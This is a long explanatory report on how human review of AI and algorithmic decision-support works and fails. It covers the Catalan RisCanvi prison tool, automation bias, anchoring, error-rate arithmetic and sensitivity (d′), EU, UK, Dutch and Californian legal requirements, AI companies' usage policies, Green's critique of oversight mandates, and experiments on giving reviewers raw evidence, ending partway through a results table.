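# Designing human review of AI recommendations: raw evidence, contrary indicators, independent judgement, time and abstention

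## What a human reviewer adds to an AI recommendation, and how review fails

Hospitals, banks, prisons and armies use software that recommends decisions, which a human reviewer must accept, change or reject before they take effect. Engineers call such software decision support. It gathers and summarises the information needed for a decision, and may also propose an answer. Several bodies of law now require a human reviewer. Whether adding a reviewer improves decisions depends on how often the reviewer catches the system's mistakes, how often the reviewer changes a correct recommendation to a wrong one, and how working arrangements affect both.

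The Catalan prison service has run this kind of arrangement since 2009. Every six months, staff interview each prisoner and score a list of risk factors. A tool named RisCanvi uses the scores to rate the risk of violent reoffending and four other outcomes as low, medium or high. About a hundred officials, called validators, then decide whether to accept each rating. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the ratings inform decisions on prison leave, transfers and parole. RisCanvi is a fixed statistical formula with no machine learning, but its validators are in the same position as someone reviewing a neural network's output.

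Two figures have made RisCanvi, an algorithm that classifies prisoners' risk of reoffending, a convenient example of failed review. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the algorithm 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest, but don't establish, that staff routinely approve the output of a tool that is wrong four times out of five. The reasons the figures don't prove this apply to any approval rate quoted on its own.

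Agudo and colleagues take the 3.2% figure from reporting by Saura and Aragó in the newspaper La Vanguardia. The order of magnitude is probably right, since Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, told AlgorithmWatch that validators match the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". But this rate covers all ratings, including the sound ones. The algorithm also uses scores that the prison's own staff entered, so validators who agree with it are partly agreeing with their colleagues.

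The 18% figure needs careful interpretation. It comes from an official 2014 recidivism study whose RisCanvi data covered only 410 prisoners, according to the Eticas Foundation, and it appears to combine medium and high ratings. In that study, the tool had rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, which is a different and much smaller quantity. *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* (Martínez Garay, 2016) is devoted to distinguishing these two measures.

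The published figures are consistent if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. In a group of 1,000, 110 would then reoffend, and the tool would flag 85 of them. It would also flag 383 of the 890 who would not reoffend. So 85 of the 468 flagged prisoners would reoffend, which matches the published 18%. Of the 532 prisoners rated low risk, 507 would not reoffend.

A reoffending rate of 18% among flagged prisoners, against 11% overall, is a weak signal. The ratings of the other 82% were not necessarily mistakes, because most people at elevated risk will still not reoffend. An official who accepts a rating goes wrong by treating it as a forecast that the prisoner will reoffend. This is easy to do when, as Agudo and colleagues point out, the people using RisCanvi never see how rarely flagged prisoners reoffend.

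The 18% also does not count dangerous prisoners who receive a reassuring rating. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, found that the probability of a randomly chosen reoffender scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender is between 0.65 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the cut-offs are set to keep false alarms low, the full version of the tool put only 28% of violent reoffenders in the high band, along with 10% of everyone else.

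It is therefore unclear whether validators agree with RisCanvi's ratings too often. Martínez Cristóbal argues that staff have set aside their own judgement, partly under pressure from an administration that prizes caution, and a prison psychologist told the newspaper Ara that teams preparing a high-risk release rely mainly on the algorithm. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If he is right, we would expect sensible validators to agree with it often. A record of what validators did when the rating was wrong would settle the question, but *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose firm Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside, as saying there is "no measurement and no inside data" on how staff handle its suggestions.

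### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Human reviewers can add value because they know things that the system does not. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the creators of the prison risk-assessment tool RisCanvi, told AlgorithmWatch that prison staff would not assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner and an Afghan industrial engineer alike, whatever the tool's output. Relying on such knowledge can also lead to prejudice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed an algorithm more readily when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. A reviewer who knows no more than the system, and is even less accurate overall, can still help if they make mistakes on different cases.

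That benefit disappears when reviewers stop using their own knowledge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. Agudo and colleagues cite a study by Lyell and colleagues in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. A reviewer with automation bias does not check the information that would expose the mistake, even when it is one click away.

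*Anchoring* is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their later judgements, and it can affect even someone who reads the whole file. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with a sham AI system assessing the defendant's guilt. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Only 25 of the 150 accepted it, but 37% of participants who saw it before giving their own verdict judged the case correctly, compared with 66% of those who gave their verdict first. Most people in the AI-first group rejected the wrong assessment when asked to confirm it, but seeing it still seems to have shifted their judgement.

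People anchor on advice whether it comes from a human or a machine. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors thought less of the advice labelled as AI, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses under either label. Barot infers that apparent deference to an algorithm may just result from not having formed an opinion beforehand. If so, telling reviewers to distrust AI would help little, and having them form an opinion before they see the advice might help more.

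A reviewer may also accept a recommendation out of *reasonable trust*, because nobody can check everything and the system has a good record on that kind of case. To an observer, a single acceptance looks the same whether it came from trust, anchoring or automation bias. The difference shows only over many cases, because a reviewer with reasonable trust looks harder where the system often fails, while one with automation bias accepts at much the same rate everywhere.

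People can also trust an algorithm too little. In forecasting tasks by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Barot summarises, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts instead, even though these had up to twice the algorithm's error rate.

Two rates describe the results of review without assuming why reviewers err. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, measured as the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. An overall acceptance rate of 97% measures neither, because it pools right and wrong recommendations.

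### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose an AI system recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A reviewer accepts 70 of the wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 70%. The reviewer also rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, so under-reliance is 5%. Because each case has only two possible answers, the reviewer corrects the 30 wrong recommendations they reject but adds 45 new errors, raising the total from 100 to 115.

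This reviewer does not look careless, because he or she overrules the AI 75 times in 1,000 cases, more than twice as often as the Catalan officials reportedly do, and catches nearly a third of its mistakes. A different reviewer could also overrule it 75 times, rejecting 60 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, and end with 55 errors. Both reviewers approve 92.5% of recommendations. With a disagreement rate of 3.2%, the total in this example could range from 68 errors, if every rejected recommendation was wrong, to 132, if every one was right.

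The general condition takes two lines. Write *p* for the AI's error rate, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance. Without review the error rate is *p*. With review it is *po*, the wrong recommendations that get through, plus (1 − *p*)*u*, the right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review helps when *po* + (1 − *p*)*u* is smaller than *p*, which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *o*) > (1 − *p*)*u*.

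The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer removes an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer adds one. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so review does harm. To break even, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than 30 correct recommendations or catch at least 45 wrong ones.

Dividing through gives the condition that (1 − *o*)/*u* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*. The reviewer must be more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one, by a factor larger than the odds that the AI is right. Here the AI's odds are 9 to 1 and the reviewer's factor is 6. The same reviewer would help with a worse system. If the AI were wrong in 300 cases, 210 errors would get through and 35 new ones would appear, for a total of 245 instead of 300. The break-even point for this reviewer is an AI error rate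 of one in seven. As the AI improves, review becomes harder to justify on error counts alone. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer's factor must exceed 99, and few people manage that on hard cases.

Errors may need to be weighted by the damage they do, not just counted. Accepting a wrong recommendation may do more damage than rejecting a right one, for instance if a rejection only leads to a second look. If it does *k* times the damage, the left side of the condition is multiplied by *k*, and the reviewer in the example is worth having once *k* is above 1.5.

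When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer. Participants in the guilt experiment could choose high, medium or low probability. Of the 125 who rejected the AI's wrong assessment, 58 chose the verdict that the testimony supported and 67 chose medium. Counting all 125 as successful oversight would considerably overstate how well the reviewers did.

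### Sensitivity, and why scepticism is not enough

Over-reliance and under-reliance tend to move in opposite directions. A reviewer who rejects everything has an over-reliance of zero and is useless. To compare reviewers or interfaces one needs a measure of how well a person tells wrong recommendations from right ones, apart from any general readiness to reject. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with radar operators and faint blips, supplies one. Its name is sensitivity, written *d′*:

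*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms).

A hit is a wrong recommendation that the reviewer rejects, so the hit rate is 1 − *o*. A false alarm is a right recommendation that the reviewer rejects, so the false-alarm rate is *u*. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and smaller proportions become negative numbers. (Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, and the 77% for RisCanvi is a sensitivity in their sense. Here the word always means *d′*.)

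The formula assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the bell curves for wrong and right recommendations overlap. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the threshold lies. In the worked example, the reviewer rejects 30% of wrong recommendations (hits) and 5% of right ones (false alarms), so *d′* = −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.12. A value of zero means the reviewer rejects wrong and right recommendations equally often.

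Suppose the designers add a banner reminding people that the AI makes mistakes. The reviewer becomes warier but learns nothing about any particular case. The threshold for rejecting a recommendation drops, so the reviewer rejects more of both the correct and the incorrect ones. The table shows how the outcomes of the 1,000 cases change as the threshold moves while *d′* stays at 1.12.

| Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | Right recommendations rejected, of 900 | Total errors |
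|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 97 |
| 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 50 | 118 | 168 |
| 70 | 248 | 278 |

Between the second row and the last, over-reliance falls from 70% to 30% but total errors more than double, so someone who measured only over-reliance would see an improvement. Under these assumptions, no threshold gets this reviewer much below 97 errors, and so small a gain over the AI's 100 hardly justifies paying a reviewer. Raising *d′* to 2 while keeping false alarms at 5% would let the reviewer catch 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations and bring total errors down to 81. An experiment on a design feature therefore has to report the rates of both over-reliance and false alarms. To measure them, the experimenters need cases whose right answer they know, including some in which the AI is wrong, with errors planted if necessary.

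### Five features meant to make review work

Agudo and colleagues describe the RisCanvi interface as showing the system's rating first and giving the official two buttons, one to validate the rating and one to modify it. The official never has to state their own judgement. Designers and regulators have proposed five main changes to such arrangements. All of them take staff time or cause delay, so it matters whether they raise sensitivity or only make rejection more common.

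- Access to the raw evidence, meaning the images, records, testimony or sensor data behind the recommendation, is meant to stop the reviewer from checking the system's answer against nothing but the system's own summary.
- An independent judgement, which the reviewer reaches and records before seeing the AI's answer, is a guard against anchoring.
- Contrary indicators (items of evidence that make the recommended conclusion less likely) and rival explanations (other hypotheses that could account for the same evidence) should keep the reviewer from reading the file only for what supports the recommendation.
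- Enough time counters approval by reflex, which Barot expects when people must decide very quickly and fall back on the algorithm's suggestion to save effort.
- A usable option to abstain, by referring, delaying or returning the case, spares an unsure reviewer a forced choice in which accepting the recommendation is the easiest way out.

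## What laws, regulators and AI companies require of human review

Civilian lawmakers have come at human review from two directions. The European Union's AI Act treats it as product safety: the developer of a risky system must build it so that people can supervise it. Data protection law starts from the person on the receiving end, who has a right not to have a machine alone decide about them. Banks, employers and public agencies then have to work out how much a human must do before the machine no longer decides alone. Hardly any of these rules mention the five features directly, so most of what follows depends on reading a few short phrases closely. (The AI Act exempts military systems, which fall under the law of armed conflict.)

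### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim of this oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

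The article then lists what the provider must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, decide not to use the system in a given situation, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

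The awareness requirement is weak, because a provider could arguably meet it with a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen. Like the banner in the worked example above, either might lead reviewers to reject more recommendations without increasing their sensitivity. Article 14 does not require the provider to show reviewers the material behind a recommendation or any evidence against it.

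*Deployers*, the organisations that use the system, have separate duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A generous reading of "support" could include enough working time, but the Act sets no minimum time and no limit on caseload.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring independent judgement, but it falls well short because both people, though working separately, start from the system's proposed match and can anchor on it. The Act's preamble adds that one of the two may be the system's own operator,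 and that an automatic log entry for each verification may be sufficient. EU or national law can also waive the second check where it would be disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, who are the most likely users of the technology.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Until the high-risk duties apply, most legal requirements for human review come from data protection law.

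### Data protection law, and review as a way out of it

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three grounds on which an organisation may still make such decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand human intervention and challenge the outcome. These duties fall on the organisation that makes the decision, and usually not on a company that only supplied the software.

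Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an obvious reason to involve a human. European regulators warn in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

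In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, in a case about Schufa, a German company that sells credit scores. According to a paper of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the court ruled that Article 22 applies if the decision on an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final decision. So a decision still counts as automated if a bank clerk signs off whatever the score implies. The weight given to the score is a better test than whether a person was present, but the ruling gives no guidance on how reviewers should work so that their own judgement influences the decision.

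Britain has since rewritten its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and organisations may make most such decisions as long as they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. The strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Earlier guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, the *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, says reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the input data along with other factors, and have real authority to go against it. The regulator may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, but not merely because they often agree with an accurate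 system.

California's rules similarly cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a human decision-maker knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision", and has authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially help a human to decide, but the agency dropped that wording. A business whose staff properly review its system's recommendations therefore owes its customers none of the notices and opt-outs in these rules.

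The table compares the four legal regimes on the five features. It also includes authority because lawmakers mention it most. "Implied" means that a reasonable reader could infer the feature from a broader phrase.

| Rule | Authority to overrule | Raw evidence | Independent judgement first | Contrary indicators, rival explanations | Time | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Demanded | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Implied at most ("support") | In part: the reviewer may decline to use the system |
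| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Demanded | Implied ("all the relevant data") | Omitted | Implied | Omitted | Omitted |
| UK GDPR Article 22A, statute alone | Implied ("meaningful") | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| California's automated decision rules | Demanded | Implied ("any other information") | Omitted | Implied | Omitted | Omitted |

All of these texts address the reviewer's authority in some form, but they mention time almost as rarely as independent judgement. More of them cover access to the evidence, which they call relevant data or information. The lack of time requirements may be surprising, because time, like authority, is easier to write into a rule than contrary evidence or prior judgement.

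A reviewer who declines to use the AI system still has to decide the case. Article 14 gives them no right to refer it to someone else or send it back for more information.

### What regulators advise

Regulators' guidance covers what the statutes leave out, but it is rarely binding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025, warning that it offers no legal interpretation. Its definitions are stricter than anything in the statutes. Oversight is "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes. The reviewer in the worked example had authority and used it, but their oversight would meet neither definition because they caught 30 errors and added 45.

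In its paper, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 article by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a technical means of overriding the system, access to the information necessary to evaluate its decisions, the agency to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risks to the people affected. The EDPS also says that organisations should give reviewers enough time, and that the amount depends on the decision. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver has committed an offence. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions, and to add safeguards accordingly.

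Its examples also show why formal authority is not enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the category, which would have satisfied a statute requiring "authority to change the decision". But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

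The Dutch authority has worked on this question the longest, partly because of how the Dutch state selects people for checks. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they first examine the risk of discrimination and a person then assesses the selected cases with meaningful human intervention. In its policy response, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, records the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office could not yet show that it did.

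Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives much of its practical advice in a draft published for consultation in March 2025. It asks whether reviewers can see the data that the algorithm used, whether they have information that it lacked, and whether they can correct an entry. It also warns against too much data, since an algorithm may use thousands of data points that no person can take in, and against numbers without context, such as a risk score of 0.5. Organisations must also limit how much further information reviewers seek, because data protection law discourages collecting more personal data than the task requires, and a request for more information can itself burden the person under review.

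The draft is unusual in discussing the order of work. It describes anchoring, and suggests testing whether reviewers have room for their own judgement by having a reviewer make several decisions before the algorithm gives any input, then comparing the two sets. This would be an occasional test, so reviewers would still see the algorithm's answer from the start in most cases. The draft also suggests that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the algorithm.

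The draft discusses rival explanations mainly through examples. An enormous sum that looks like fraud may be the result of a misplaced comma. An empty address field may belong to someone whose address is protected, and a warehouse worker who clocked in late may have been at the dentist. The authority expects a human to think of these explanations. It could have told organisations to make the reviewer name one innocent explanation before confirming a flag, but did not. It does propose mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that a reviewer can't assume everyone on the list is there for a reason.

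The draft gives no figure for workload, because the right amount of time depends on the decision, but it includes questions about how many cases reviewers handle per day and whether they have a quota. It also makes a point about authority that is missing from the statutes: staff who are punished for wrongly overruling the algorithm will stop overruling it.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it keeps the draft's four headings (people, technology and design, process, governance) and covers manageable workloads, authority to override, and monitoring through measures such as override rates. The tracker's verbs "requires" and "mandates" overstate the document's force. In its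 press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority calls it practical help for organisations, built around examples and questions. Ignoring the guidance breaks no rule in itself, but it is risky because the same authority decides whether an organisation's human intervention was meaningful.

### Company policies and design guidance

AI companies also impose conditions by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, employment, housing, insurance, medicine, migration and law enforcement. The clause requires a review but leaves the customer to decide how the reviewer works.

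Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific about who reviews and when. In high-risk fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it goes out or becomes final. This requirement applies only when the output reaches consumers, not when a business uses the model for another business. Both policies require the customer to organise the review. By contrast, Article 14 requires the developer to supply a system that a person can oversee, although a general-purpose model only comes under that article once someone builds it into a high-risk system.

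A professional qualification helps a reviewer who looks at the case properly, but the experiment with doctors described above suggests that it does not prevent anchoring.

Companies' design guidance is voluntary, but it gets closer to the five features. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Microsoft researchers led by Amershi, lists 18 recommendations for interfaces, including making clear how well the system performs its task and making its output easy to dismiss or correct. *Overreliance on AI* (2022), Passi and Vorvoreanu's research review for Microsoft, discusses one remedy for overreliance called cognitive forcing, which adds an interface step such as making users decide first or wait.

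Google's *People + AI Guidebook* tells designers to help users calibrate their trust, so that they rely on the system where it performs well and check its output elsewhere. One technique it suggests is to show several likely answers instead of one. This resembles a list of rival explanations, but they all come from the same system, so the list won't include the right answer if the model missed it.

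These documents mostly concern consumer products, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Designers who use their advice for a parole board or a benefits office would need to check that it applies there.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

All of these rules assume that a person in the right position, with the right powers, can supervise an algorithm. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School and co-author of the experiment on race and risk scores described above, challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". His argument has four steps.

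1. Governments let algorithms into important decisions on the understanding that a person will catch the mistakes and supply the judgement that the algorithm lacks.
2. People can't reliably do this. They accept bad advice, and they overrule good advice, sometimes in ways that reflect their own prejudices.
3. A policy that requires oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults largely where they were.
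4. The same policy makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who approved the decision.

Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight give a false sense of security and help legitimise systems that governments should not be using. He thinks an oversight rule can do more damage than no rule, because without one an agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

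In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and trusted judges to use their discretion. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an official in this position a "moral crumple zone", the part of the system that absorbs the blame when the machine fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has adopted her term.

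Most of the dispute is over the second step, which newer evidence gives some support. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and some with recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Green stressed working conditions when he spoke to the Financial Times in 2025. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

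But employers can change a tight schedule. The first reply is therefore that evidence of poor oversight under present arrangements doesn't show that people would oversee badly under better ones. The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues imply that oversight can work when an organisation sets it up properly. Green considers improvements, including having people decide before they see the advice, but doubts that they do enough to rescue the policies. His second step is too strong if it means that nobody can ever perform this oversight, since a sharp enough reviewer of a weak enough system can meet the break-even condition above. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that these reviewers can do it, which fits most of the 41 policies.

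A second reply is that people also decide imperfectly on their own. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in its draft that a person's way of reaching a decision is not always better or more transparent than an algorithm's, and that human discretion can introduce biases the algorithm lacks. This is a weaker objection to Green than it may seem, because he doesn't claim that officials decide well unaided, only that adding them to a poor algorithm doesn't make it a good one.

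Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is one of several jobs lawmakers give to a human in the loop. The human may also be there to take responsibility, to explain the decision to the person affected, or to respect that person's dignity. A claimant who is heard by someone able to listen may benefit even if the error rate stays the same. This would justify a right to speak to a human, but it does little to justify having an official approve a file without ever meeting the person it concerns. Most of the review in question works that way.

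Green would shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable but would keep them and design institutions on the assumption that they will fail. He borrows principles from democratic government, such as mandates that expire, decisions by more than one person, and a duty to give reasons that others can challenge. The EDPS lists institutionalised distrust, audits and sampling among its practical approaches.

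The public-approval stage of Green's scheme is harder to extend beyond government, which was his subject, because a bank or an employer has no electorate to ask. Democratic bodies also approve bad systems, sometimes because the systems are popular. The demand for evidence is easier to extend, and a regulator could impose it on private companies now. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch draft recommends gathering this evidence through a kind of mystery shopping, in which the organisation feeds misleading data or wrong outputs into the process and checks whether reviewers notice. The draft also suggests a simpler measure, counting how often reviewers overrule the system, as a starting point for further investigation.

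## Giving the reviewer the raw evidence

Reviewers can catch an error, planted or real, only if they have something to compare the system's output with. Part of that comes from their own knowledge of the job, but the rest has to come from the case itself, and how much of the case they see depends on what the designers put on the screen.

### Four things a system can hand over

An AI system can give the reviewer the raw evidence, a summary of that evidence, an explanation of the model's reasoning, or a recommended action, and many systems give several of these at once. Summaries are easy to confuse with explanations, which describe the model rather than the case.

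Suppose a man has hit his head, and an AI system checks his CT scan for bleeding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs and outputs of a typical system for reading head scans.

- The raw evidence is the full series of images, together with his medical notes, any earlier scans and the man himself, who may be able to say what happened.
- A summary might read "bright area on the left side, no swelling". It leaves out how sharp the images are, although these systems do worse when the patient has moved. It also leaves out anything that the developers did not train the model to name, perhaps a fracture.
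- An explanation might be a coloured overlay on the area that raised the model's score, with a probability of 80%. The overlay does not show whether the bright area is blood or a harmless deposit of calcium, which is one of the things that confuse such systems.
- A recommended action might be "suspected bleed: read this scan first". By now the location, the image quality and the possibility of calcium have all gone.

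The summary, the overlay and the recommendation also leave out whatever the system never selected. According to Gaube and colleagues, the inputs are the images, the scanner settings and sometimes a little clinical data. A scan from two years ago that shows the same bright spot would probably settle the question in seconds, but the model would never receive it, so the summary could not link to it. The system may also receive evidence and not select it, such as a thin bleed on another image that scored too low to flag. A reviewer who looks only where the overlay points will miss that bleed too.

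*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the usual division of labour, in which the system gathers and interprets the information and the human remains mainly as a "safety checkpoint". Human-factors researchers call the reduction of detail during this process information abstraction. Narayanan and Feigh examine its effect on human supervisors in *Designing for oversight* (2026).

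### When an explanation helps

Explanations of a model's reasoning have had mixed results in experiments, although developers hoped for years that they would solve this problem by helping reviewers see where the model went wrong. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that this is because an explanation helps only so far as it lets a person verify that the answer is correct, which even an accurate account of the model's reasoning may not do. They add that most real tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the style of explanation.

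A maze is one of the exceptions. If an AI system says "take the left exit" and draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They assume that a reviewer weighs effort against reward when choosing whether to accept the answer unchecked, use the explanation to check it, or solve the problem unaided. An explanation reduces over-reliance when checking with it takes clearly less effort than solving the task. A drawn route adds little on an easy maze, because solving the maze already takes little effort. On a hard maze it saves a lot of work, so people check more and accept fewer wrong answers. The benefit shrinks if the explanation is hard to read and grows if people earn more for being right.

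Both arguments support giving the reviewer the raw evidence. If an explanation refers to a document, the reviewer needs the document to check it, and needs it close at hand to check it easily. Both also imply that a fluent explanation can cause problems when it offers nothing to check. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation contest. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's pass-or-reject recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that the rationales made people follow the AI more, especially when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance. These are second-hand business-press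 accounts and deserve limited weight, but the result is what Fok and Weld would expect, because a written rationale gives an evaluator little to check a promising idea against.

### Readers who could open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of how people use evidence and explanations together. They recruited 208 people online and gave each eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. A language model had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage, and it was wrong on half of them. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's answer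 or do more research.

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, between 10% and 28% of people clicked them. The researchers think that placing the documents in the same window explains much of the difference, though their participants may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than people took the question-answering tasks in the earlier studies.

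The explanations hardly changed how well people judged the AI. The table gives the rates for each group and the *d′* calculated from those group averages.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 39.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 |
| Of the certainty | 32.1% | 28.6% | 1.03 |
| None | 35.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 |

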